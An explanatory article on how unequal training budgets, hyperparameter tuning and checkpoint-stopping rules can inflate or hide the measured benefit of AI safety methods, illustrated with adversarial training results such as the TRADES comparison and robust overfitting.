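# Unequal Training Budgets and Stopping Rules in Comparisons of AI Safety Methods

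## How a safety method is compared with a baseline

Most research on making AI systems safer relies on comparisons. A team proposes a method, such as one that makes an image classifier harder to fool or a chatbot less likely to help with a crime, and tests it against an existing method, called the baseline. If the new method scores better, the team publishes the difference as evidence that it works.

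Suppose a paper reports a safety score of 80 for a new method and 70 for its baseline. The researchers trained the baseline for half as long as the new method and left it on its default settings, but tried dozens of settings for the new method. Anyone who repeats the two runs will get roughly the same scores. However, with full-length training and equally careful tuning, the baseline might have scored 77 or 82, and a reader cannot tell which from the published figures.

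### Training runs, test sets and seeds

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions or billions. During training, a program feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Each adjustment of the values is a step, one pass through all the examples is an epoch, and the whole process is a training run. During the run, the program usually saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the researchers can report the score of any one of them.

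Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how large each update to the model should be (the learning rate), how many examples go into a batch, and how heavily to penalize unsafe behavior. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. Researchers tune a method by training it under several configurations and keeping the one that does best.

Researchers need to judge what does best on data that was not used in training, so they divide their data into three sets. They train on the training set, use the validation set to make decisions such as which configuration or checkpoint to keep, and use the test set once, for a final measurement after all the decisions. The division is less clear for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it generates its own data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) still requires that the final score come from scenarios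 that played no part in the design.

Chance also affects a method's score, because a model's starting values and the order of its training examples are random. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, and a run with another seed produces a somewhat different model and score. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) therefore treats a published score as one draw of a random variable. It includes the search for hyperparameters among the sources of variation, since a search can be lucky or unlucky.

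The baseline is like the control group in a drug trial. If the patients on the new drug also got better nursing, the nursing is a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could produce the result. Machine learning researchers run both the new method and the baseline themselves, and they have a stake in the new method. They can bias the comparison without acting in bad faith. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of researchers who pick a learning rate schedule because it suits their new technique, without knowing whether it suits the baseline.

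### Training budget, tuning budget and stopping rule

The training budget is how much training one run receives. Researchers count it in steps, epochs, tokens (the word fragments that language models process), interactions with an environment, or computing time. Two methods trained for the same number of hours can take very different numbers of steps. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) gave every model in a study of physics simulations twelve hours on the same type of chip. The models completed between 4 and 596 epochs in that time, depending on the dataset and the configuration. A baseline is undertrained if its run is too short to show what it can do.

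The tuning budget is how many configurations the researchers tried for a method, or how much computing they used to try them. The best of fifty tries tends to beat the best of three even when the two methods are equally good. A baseline is under-tuned if the researchers searched for its best configuration less carefully than they did for the safety method's.

The stopping rule determines when training ends or which checkpoint is reported. It can be a fixed number of steps. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which studies how harmless-looking training data can weaken a language model's safety, trains for 300 steps in its main comparison, reports the model at step 300, and separately labels the runs it extends to 1,000. Many researchers instead use early stopping: they check the validation score at intervals and halt when it has failed to improve for a set number of checks, called the "patience".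 With early stopping, a method and its baseline can easily end up under different rules. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the patience is 5 for an ordinarily trained image classifier and 7 for classifiers trained to resist attack. The difference is small, and the paper gives a sensible reason for it, which is that the attack-resistant models have noisier validation scores.

The three quantities also affect one another. In the study by Pincha and colleagues, seven of the seventeen selected runs hit the time limit while their error was still falling. Early stopping ended the other ten, but the researchers warn against concluding that those models had finished learning. They had chosen the patience and the learning-rate schedule within the same twelve-hour limit, and a longer limit might have favored other choices.

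Two other faults often appear in the same papers and need a different remedy. One is too few seeds. If each method was run only once or twice, the better score may be luck, and more runs will show whether it was. More runs will not correct for searching one method's configurations more thoroughly than the other's. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out that repeated seeds measure how much one configuration varies, while additional configurations show how good the method can get. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92 percent of their algorithm-dataset pairs.

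The other fault is leakage of test data, which happens when researchers use the test set to make decisions and then report the score on that same set. The score is too high because they have picked the model that happened to suit those examples. Leakage and unequal budgets can each occur without the other.

### Splitting a reported gap into parts

Provided that the test set is clean, a reported gap has three parts:

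reported gap = effect of the method + effect of unequal budgets + chance

The effect of a safety method is the gap between it and the baseline, averaged over many seeds, when both have the same training budget, tuning budget and stopping rule. The effect of unequal budgets is how much that average gap changes when any of the three differ. Chance is the part of the gap that changes when someone repeats the experiment with new seeds.

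In the opening case, suppose that 80 and 70 are averages over so many seeds that chance hardly matters, and that the baseline reaches 77 once it gets the longer run and the careful search. Then

80 − 70 = (80 − 77) + (77 − 70)

so the method accounts for 3 points and the unequal budgets for 7. If the baseline reaches 82 instead, the method's effect is −2 and the budgets account for 12. The paper would have reported a clear win for the worse method.

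Unequal budgets can also make a new method look worse than it is. Suppose several groups have refined a baseline over the years until it scores 76, while a new method scores 75 after a single run on a first guess at the settings. The reported gap is −1. If the new method would reach 80 with the same refinement, its own effect is +4, and the unequal budgets have lowered the reported gap by 5. Bista notes both errors: a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look good, and an unfair comparison can make a good one look poor. Researchers sometimes deliberately favor the baseline. *SORA* (2026), which presents a faster way of training attack-resistant classifiers, reports spending at least as much time on the hyperparameter search for many of the baselines as for its own method, which used one fixed set of hyperparameters across datasets. If the fixed set kept the method below its best, the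 results understate its effect.

Running four times as many seeds halves the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference between a method and its baseline, but it doesn't reduce the error caused by unequal training budgets. A paper with twenty seeds and an undertrained baseline gives a precise estimate of a difference that includes the effect of unequal training, and its narrow error bars make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

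Few researchers have measured how much each fault in a comparison contributes to a method's apparent advantage. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) did so for their own program, which chooses and tunes prediction models automatically and had appeared to beat two established competitors. They found that the program picked its models by their test scores and ran for a median of 120 seconds on a nominal budget of 60. After they corrected both faults and reran part of the comparison, the share of datasets on which the program came first fell from 59.4 to 34.3 percent, about what one would expect from three equally good systems. They attribute 4.8 points of the drop to the use of test scores and most of the rest to the unequal computing time.

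Even when a safety method and its baseline get the same training budget, the result can depend on which budget is chosen. Researchers can match unequal budgets at the larger or the smaller one, and a method that learns fast and then levels off may beat the baseline at 1,000 steps but lose to it at 10,000. A comparison at a single budget therefore measures the method's effect only at that budget.

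### Adversarial training, safe reinforcement learning and preference optimization

Most of the evidence on unequal comparisons in safety research comes from three families of method.

An image classifier can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Adversarial training creates such altered images during training and trains the model to classify them correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines it as a min–max problem in which an inner search looks for the permitted alteration that raises the model's error the most, and an outer search adjusts the model to reduce that worst-case error. The inner search takes 20 steps in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, so one step of adversarial training requires many times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Researchers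 report the accuracy on unaltered images together with the robust error, the share of images the classifier gets wrong after the alteration.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) adds a cost for unsafe events and a limit on that cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing such agents, uses the most common formulation, in which the goal is to find the behavior with the highest expected reward R whose expected cost C does not exceed the limit d. It Counts an agent as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25, and it trains each agent for 500 million environment steps. A frequent baseline is the Lagrangian method, which maximizes R − λC, raising the weight λ while the agent's cost is over the limit and lowering it while the cost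 is under the limit.

Preference optimization trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. The older procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) divides into three stages. Developers first train the model on good sample answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the language model's answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Researchers comparing RLHF with DPO therefore have to equalize more than the number of training steps, because each stage has its own length and hyperparameters.

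### Why safety comparisons are especially exposed

A safety method needs two scores, one for usefulness and one for harm, because a model that does nothing is harmless but useless. In adversarial training, the scores are accuracy on ordinary inputs and robust error, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that improving robustness often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. In safe RL, the scores are reward and cost. For language models, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, a variant of RLHF that treats helpfulness and harmlessness as separate objectives and balances them with the Lagrangian method.

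When a new method and its baseline are compared on both usefulness and safety, unequal training budgets can bias the two results in opposite directions. A robot that has barely learned to move collides with very little, so if the baseline's training is cut short, it will look less useful than the new method but also safer. An undertrained baseline can therefore make the new method look better than it should on usefulness and worse than it should on safety. If a paper reports only one of these scores, readers can't tell whether the comparison favors the new method or puts it at a disadvantage.

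The two scores can also change at different times within a single run, so the stopping rule can strongly affect the result. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained language models to write insecure code. Where this led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the coding task before those answers appeared. An early checkpoint from such a run would therefore look safer than a late one. Training may continue past the safest checkpoint if the stopping rule depends only on usefulness, or end before the model is useful if the rule depends only on harm.

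Safety results also tend to be reported as pass or fail. With a cost limit of 25, an agent at 24 passes and an agent at 26 fails, so a two-point difference caused by unequal training budgets can reverse the result, even though it would matter little in a ranking. These results may also influence decisions outside research. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become the de facto justification for deploying a system. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) describes such scores as increasingly common evidence in deployment, audits and governance, although they depend on the details of the test procedure.

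It is less certain how directly published numbers influence such decisions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) draws on interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. Those who worked in industry said that safety evaluations inform consequential decisions at their companies, but that their companies do not rely on published benchmarks for this. Published comparisons may have more influence earlier, when a developer chooses which safety method to build into a system.

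## Unequal tuning effort and what it does to a score

### The best of several tries

Researchers usually publish the score of their best configuration, so a larger tuning budget alone can raise a method's score. Basic probability gives the size of the increase.

Suppose two teams unknowingly test the same method under different names. The validation scores of randomly chosen configurations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4. One team tries 3 configurations and the other tries 12. On average, the best of 3 draws from a normal distribution lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 lies 1.63 above it. The expected scores are

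3 configurations: 70 + 0.85 × 4 = 73.4

12 configurations: 70 + 1.63 × 4 = 76.5

so the version with more tuning looks about 3 points better. It will also win four times out of five, because each of the 15 configurations is equally likely to be the best and 12 of them belong to the same team. The advantage shrinks as both teams try more. With 50 and 200 configurations, the expected scores are 79 and 81, a gap of 2 points for the same fourfold difference in effort.

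The 3-point gap may disappear in a rerun, depending on what caused the spread of scores. If the configurations differed only by luck, both teams will score about 70 with new seeds. If some configurations really are better than others, the gap will persist however many seeds are run. In that case, the team that tried 12 has a better model but not a better method, and the other team could catch up by searching longer.

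The same effect occurs on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated a developer who privately tests several variants of a chatbot and submits the best one. Testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 rating points. Real variants may gain less, because models from one family tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) shows that the inflation depends on how correlated the variants' scores are. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of r between every pair, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.92, which the paper measured for one family of models under one way of resampling the test, the 3-point gap in the example would fall to 0.9.

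A pass mark for safety makes the problem worse. Suppose every configuration of an agent has a true average cost of 26, just over a limit of 25, and the measured cost has a standard deviation of 2. A single configuration then has a 31 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes rises to 67 percent with 3 configurations and 99 percent with 12, so a team that tries enough of them will almost certainly find an agent that appears safe even though its true cost is over the limit.

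### Expected best score at a given tuning budget

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish the expected best score for every tuning budget up to the one they used, instead of the final maximum alone. This requires no extra training, because the search has already produced the scores. It does require random search, in which researchers draw each configuration at random and independently of the others. The estimate is

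E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here n is the tuning budget, V is the validation score of a randomly drawn configuration, and the sum runs over every score v that the researchers observed. P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N configurations they trained that scored v or less, and P(V < v) is the share that scored less than v. The best of n configurations scores at most v only if all n do, which happens with probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting P(V < v)ⁿ leaves the probability that the best score is exactly v. The formula multiplies each score by that probability and adds up the results.

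Two methods can swap ranks as n grows. Suppose a steady method's configurations score 68 or 72 with equal probability, while an erratic method's configurations score 60 with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1. For the erratic method, the formula gives 60 × 0.9ⁿ + 80 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Configurations tried | Steady method | Erratic method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 65.4 |
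| 9 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| 20 | 72.0 | 77.6 |

A researcher who stops after 3 configurations of each method will prefer the steady method, while one who tries 20 of each will prefer the erratic one.

Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing in real data. They used logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a neural network to sort film reviews into five grades, and tried 50 random configurations of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about 10 configurations, and the neural network led after that.

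They also used the curves to estimate how much tuning other groups had done for published results when those groups hadn't reported it. In one of these papers, a new model had beaten three others at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the published scores took about 2 random configurations for the simplest baseline and about 20 for the new model. With a larger budget, all four models scored well above their published figures, and which model scored best depended on the budget. These estimates are rough because the original paper did not report its search ranges, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose their own.

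Later work found statistical problems with the curves. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula in effect draws n scores from the observed N with replacement, so it can count one configuration twice where a real search would have tried two. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased version, but having too few configurations causes a larger error. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) drew different samples of 25 configurations from the same search data for two text classifiers. Whether one classifier's curve ever overtook the other's depended on the sample. Lourie and colleagues therefore put confidence bands around each curve, which show when the data are too limited to rank two methods.

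### Tuning in reinforcement learning

Agents that learn by trial and error are sensitive to both their hyperparameters and their seeds, so a search can easily settle on a configuration that was merely lucky. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured both effects in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They tested three widely used learning algorithms on tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to making simulated robots walk. They varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters per algorithm and ran every setting with five seeds. The worst value of a hyperparameter came within one standard deviation of the best value in only 7 of 126 cases.

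They then let automatic search programs tune the agents, each with a budget equal to ten full training runs, and tested the best configurations on seeds not used in the search. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a jointed arm upward, a program called DEHB found configurations with an average penalty of 71 on its single tuning seed and 341 on new seeds. Tuning on five seeds did not help, as the penalty rose from 79 to 465. With plain random search the penalty rose less, from 78 to 137 with one tuning seed and from 88 to 99 with three. The results varied widely between repeated searches, so the exact ratios mean little, but scores were often much worse on new seeds.

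A paper can therefore create a gap between equal methods by reporting its own method on the tuning seeds and the baseline on new ones. In the worst of these cases, the results 79 and 465 come from the same configurations. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the choice between validation and test data. Models tuned on the test set have an unfair advantage over models tuned on validation data, but when researchers tune every model on the test set, the ranking rarely changes because the scores are inflated by similar amounts.

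Eimer and colleagues also compared automatic search with tuning by hand. The developers of one video-game agent had used 810 runs to tune it. With a budget of 64 runs, DEHB found configurations that ranked slightly better than the hand-tuned ones on average across three games. The number of runs is therefore an imperfect measure of tuning effort, because a good search procedure needs fewer runs to find configurations of the same quality.

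Later studies support the main findings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which a researcher picks hyperparameters on a few tasks and then compares algorithms. The conclusions varied widely even when the researcher chose the hyperparameters using 100 seeds, and varied more with three. Tomilin and colleagues could not rank safe RL methods with three seeds.

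The largest test so far is by Omi and colleagues, who trained 162,864 agents on fixed recordings of behavior, with up to 200 configurations for each algorithm and dataset. The algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL when both used settings from the original papers or close substitutes, but IQL ranked higher after tuning. On tasks with continuous movements, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A researcher who stops tuning when the scores level off may therefore stop too early to tell which algorithm is better. On Atari games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 configurations, while the scores kept rising.

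### How the search space can reverse a result

Researchers choose which hyperparameters to vary, and over what range, before a search begins. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that this choice alone can lead to opposite conclusions, a problem they call "hyperparameter deception".

Cooper and colleagues give an example using optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its error. A well-known study had compared simple optimizers, such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with Adam, which scales the change to each parameter separately. That study tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Cooper and colleagues repeated it on an image classifier and confirmed that SGD was more accurate. When they also varied ε, a number that Adam adds to a divisor to avoid dividing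 by zero, the optimizers were about equally accurate.

A significance test would not have exposed the problem. It shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce under the chosen ranges, and SGD did beat Adam under the original ones. Cooper and colleagues argue that researchers can't treat the choice of ranges as another source of random error, since nobody draws them from a known distribution.

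In their follow-up search, the useful values of ε lay between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², while the usual default is 10⁻⁸. Values that large overwhelm the quantity Adam uses to scale each change, so Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous change. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, still count this as a result for Adam, though one could object that Adam caught up only because it no longer worked as Adam. They argue that an optimizer that can imitate another should never do worse than it when tuning is unlimited, and in their experiments Adam never did. They suggest that the search space may be the single most important reason for the rankings in the literature.

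Cooper and colleagues call a procedure deceptive if someone with a fixed amount of computing time could reliably use it to support either a conclusion or its opposite. To prevent this, they propose running a long random search, splitting the results into groups, and accepting a conclusion only if every group supports it. This method is guaranteed not to be deceptive if the permitted search ranges differ by no more than a set amount.

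The team tested a looser version with 200 configurations per optimizer. They repeatedly drew small samples and recorded which conclusion each supported. About 79 percent of the samples contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who requires 75 percent agreement would reject the claim, while one who requires 80 percent would draw no conclusion. The method prevents contradictory conclusions but not false ones, and researchers still have to agree on which ranges are reasonable.

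### Four meanings of equal effort

"Equal tuning effort" can mean the same number of configurations, the same computing time, the same search space, or the same chance to perform well. These can differ substantially when a paper compares a method that has one hyperparameter with a method that has four, or a new method with a baseline that other groups have tuned for years.

Giving each method the same small number of trials favors the method with fewer hyperparameters to tune. Twelve configurations cover one hyperparameter closely, but a grid with three values for each of four hyperparameters has 81 points. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) compared tuning Adam's learning rate alone with tuning all four of its hyperparameters. On classification tasks, tuning only the learning rate gave better average results up to a budget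 of 16 configurations. With larger budgets, tuning all four did better on some tasks, though its poorer searches still ended far behind.

Giving each method the same number of trials also fails to account for what earlier groups learned. If years of use have narrowed a baseline's hyperparameters to a good range, twelve trials within that range are more useful than twelve in an unexplored one. Dodge and colleagues note that it is often impossible to measure how much past experience contributed to such a range.

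**Equal compute.** *DeepOBS* (2019), a set of test problems for optimizers, calls for giving every method the same computational budget, particularly when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. This accounts for the computing time each run takes, which is especially long in adversarial training. However, it can bring back the gap in the opening example. With 120 hours of computing, a method that needs 10 hours per run gets 12 configurations, while one that needs 40 gets 3.

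For a developer with a fixed budget, the resulting advantage is real, because needing little compute per run is a merit of the method. But it is misleading for anyone who wants to know which method can be made safest. Equal compute also doesn't account for the larger space that a method with four hyperparameters has to search, or for the hours that earlier groups spent on the baseline.

**Equal search space.** Giving every method the same settings or ranges can be unfair, because a hyperparameter with the same name can have different effects in different methods. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and about 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. A method with four hyperparameters and a method with one have no common search space. Researchers can fix the three extra settings,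 but *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) points out that the boundary between a hyperparameter and a fixed design choice is fuzzy. A developer could tune three settings privately and then present them as part of the design.

Settings inherited from earlier work help an established baseline only when the earlier problem resembles the new one, and they can otherwise be a handicap. Wen and colleagues found that several papers proposing new optimizers had copied their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Papers on new optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no speedup exceeded 1.4 times, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times.

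One way to give methods an equal chance to perform well is to treat the recommended search range as part of the method, as Teja S and colleagues do, so that developers have to supply both. The AlgoPerf competition for training algorithms works this way. As *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains, entrants in one track supply a search space, the organizers draw five configurations from it, and the score uses whichever reaches the target fastest. A separate track requires the algorithm to tune itself during the timed run. Under this approach, a method with four hyperparameters can compete if its developers know where good values lie, and a baseline's inherited tuning counts as an advantage because its users benefit from it too.

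This definition comes closest to what someone choosing a method needs to know, but it can leave much of the tuning uncounted. A developer may use a thousand runs to find a narrow search range and then enter the comparison with a budget of five. Teja S and colleagues estimated their ranges from a broad search on the same task suite they used for the comparison, and did not count that search toward the budget. AlgoPerf limits the problem by requiring one algorithm and one search space to work on many different tasks, a safeguard that a comparison on one or two tasks lacks.

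Some results are informative even when budgets are unequal. Dodge and colleagues observe that if the model with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tuning would not change the conclusion. If the model with the larger budget wins, the reason may be the model, the budget or both. A lightly tuned safety method that beats a thoroughly tuned baseline is therefore better evidence for the method than a thoroughly tuned method that beats a lightly tuned baseline by the same margin.

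## Stopping rules, and the case of adversarial training

After a team settles on a configuration, it still has to choose which checkpoint from the training run to report. In adversarial training, that choice has sometimes changed the score more than the new method did.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to train every method for the same number of steps, fixed in advance, and report the final model. This favors methods that happen to peak near that number. Slower methods stop while they are still improving, and methods that deteriorate under long training are measured only after they have declined.

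Other papers report the last checkpoint of each method's own training schedule, and the schedules can differ in length. This favors methods whose performance doesn't decline with further training, and developers who chose a good schedule length. If a team notices that its method gets worse after 76 epochs, it can publish a 76-epoch schedule. The paper then reports the last checkpoint, as it does for other methods, but the team has in effect stopped early.

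Researchers can instead test every saved checkpoint on the validation set and report the one with the best score. This rule doesn't penalize methods that peak early and then decline, but it favors methods with erratic scores, because those scores reach more high points.

Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set favors the same methods and also leaks test data into model selection. Suppose a classifier's true robust error stays at 45 percent across 100 checkpoints. On a test set of 10,000 images, the measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the 100 measurements were independent, the lowest would on average be 2.5 standard deviations, or about 1.25 points, below the true value. Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller. If every pair has a correlation of r = 0.9, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), as it is for similar chatbots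 on a leaderboard, and falls to about 0.4 points.

Runs that share a stopping rule can still get unequal amounts of training. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, fixed a single stopping rule before its experiments began. Three runs that differed only in their seeds had nearly identical validation curves, with no clear peak, yet they stopped as much as 145 epochs apart. When a curve is flat, tiny fluctuations can determine when the rule stops a run. The difference in training length does little harm if nothing else is changing, but a model's safety can change while its validation accuracy stays level.

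### Adversarial training, step by step

Much of the research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In the usual setup, an attacker can change each color value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 3 percent of its full range.

A training step begins with a batch of images, to which the program adds small random alterations. For each pixel, it then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the model's error, and moves the pixel by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction. If the total change to a pixel exceeds the limit, the program pulls it back:

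δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(g), −ε, ε)

δ is the alteration so far, and g is the gradient, which shows how the error responds to each pixel. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, normally repeat this step 10 times per batch, with α = 2/255. The program then adjusts the model itself to reduce its error on the altered images, and moves on to the next batch.

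Researchers call this attack projected gradient descent (PGD). To measure robust error, they run the same kind of attack on the test images without changing the model. Robust accuracy is 100 percent minus robust error.

### Robust overfitting and the TRADES comparison

In ordinary image classification, the error on test images usually keeps falling or levels off as training continues, so many researchers train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues showed that this habit seriously harms results in adversarial training.

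Rice and colleagues trained a standard adversarial model on CIFAR-10 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the robust error on the test images fell to 43.2 percent. It then rose to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it in every dataset they tried. On photographs of house numbers, the robust error rose from a best value of 39.0 percent to 45.6 percent at the end, and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7 to 85.5 percent. Gentler learning-rate schedules did not prevent the rise, and their best checkpoints were worse than the original schedule's.

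The finding changed the standing of TRADES, a 2019 method that adjusts the balance between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness. The TRADES paper had reported a robust error of 43.4 percent from an early checkpoint, which the field regarded as a substantial improvement on standard adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran the published program to the end of a full-length schedule, the error rose to 50.6 percent.

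| Robust error on CIFAR-10 | Early checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 43.4% | 50.6% |

TRADES appears 8.0 points better than standard training when TRADES is evaluated at its early checkpoint and standard training at the end of its run. When both are evaluated at their early checkpoints, standard training is ahead by 0.2 points, and when both are evaluated at the end, TRADES is ahead by 0.8. Almost all of the 8-point gain therefore comes from the unequal stopping rules.

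The four figures come from imperfectly matched tests. The 43.4 percent error is the TRADES developers' own result, while the best checkpoint in the rerun had an error of 44.1 percent. Rice and colleagues therefore made a closer comparison, using the same network architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES developers. The best checkpoint from standard adversarial training then had an error of 42.3 percent, 1.1 points lower than the published TRADES result. Under Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger attack, the errors were 43.2 percent for standard training and 45.0 percent for TRADES.

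Rice and colleagues had picked the standard model's best checkpoint by its test error, which is leakage. To see how much this mattered, they set aside 1,000 training images as a validation set, trained a smaller network on the rest, and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the validation set. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9 percent, against 46.7 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Leakage therefore lowered the error by about 0.2 points in this case, far less than the 8-point difference between choosing an early and a late checkpoint.

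They also tried to improve on early stopping by penalizing large parameter values, blanking out parts of the images, and blending pairs of images. At the end of training, these techniques gave robust errors between 48.8 and 55.2 percent, worse than the 46.9 percent from early stopping alone. Adding early stopping to them helped little.

Extra data was the exception. Rice and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional unlabeled images and added them to the training set. The best checkpoint reached a robust error of 40.2 percent, but the error swung by several points from one epoch to the next and averaged 47.1 percent at the end of training, so the improvement depended on picking a good checkpoint. Although they used the test set to pick it, luck on 10,000 images could explain only a small part of a gap of more than 6 points.

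Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer methods had claimed over standard adversarial training. They urged researchers to choose checkpoints on validation sets and to examine the whole learning curve. The comparison they examined in detail, with TRADES, was also unequal in another way.

### Weight decay and the recovery of TRADES

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that early stopping could not fully explain the gains in robustness, because the standard training in the study by Rice and colleagues was much more robust than the original 2018 version even without it. TRADES had used early stopping from the start. Its program lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and ended at epoch 76.

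To find what else differed, they went through the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images. Only TRADES and the version by Rice and colleagues stopped training early. Weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step, was set to 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

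Pang and colleagues ran standard adversarial training with different weight decay values, keeping the architecture, the number of epochs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint the same. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy under a 10-step attack from 49.5 to 56.6 percent, but increased accuracy on ordinary images only from 85.9 to 86.1 percent. A researcher who tuned weight decay for ordinary accuracy would therefore have had little reason to prefer the much more robust model.

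Weight decay and stopping also interact. With a smaller weight decay, the model learned faster and robust overfitting began sooner, so models with low weight decay might have done worse only because the training schedule was too long for them. Pang and colleagues tested this by lowering the learning rate at epoch 40, before the overfitting began. The models with small weight decay then matched the others on ordinary images but were still less robust.

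TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for standard training. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values and tested them with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The results on one of their networks were as follows.

| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
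| Standard adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

At equal weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value used. If TRADES keeps its original weight decay while standard training gets the better value, standard training leads by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues had corrected one inequality that favored TRADES but left another that worked against it.

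On a larger network, the retrained TRADES reached 54.4 percent, compared with 53.4 percent for the model that Rice and colleagues had released with the same architecture. That put TRADES back at the top of the AutoAttack leaderboard among methods that used no extra data. Equal treatment can therefore restore a claim as well as overturn one, although the restored lead was much smaller than the original 8 points. The lead shrinks to 0.7 points if standard training uses the best settings that Pang and colleagues tried for it on that network. Under the weaker 10-step attack, the two methods are about equal on the same network. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

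### Choosing a checkpoint by usefulness alone

Early stopping helps only if the validation score measures the property that matters. In adversarial training, ordinary accuracy can keep rising after robustness has begun to fall. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the SGD optimizer. Between the most robust checkpoint and the last one, ordinary accuracy rose from 78.6 to 82.4 percent, while robust accuracy fell from 45.8 to 41.7 percent. Choosing between these two checkpoints by ordinary accuracy would have selected the less robust one.

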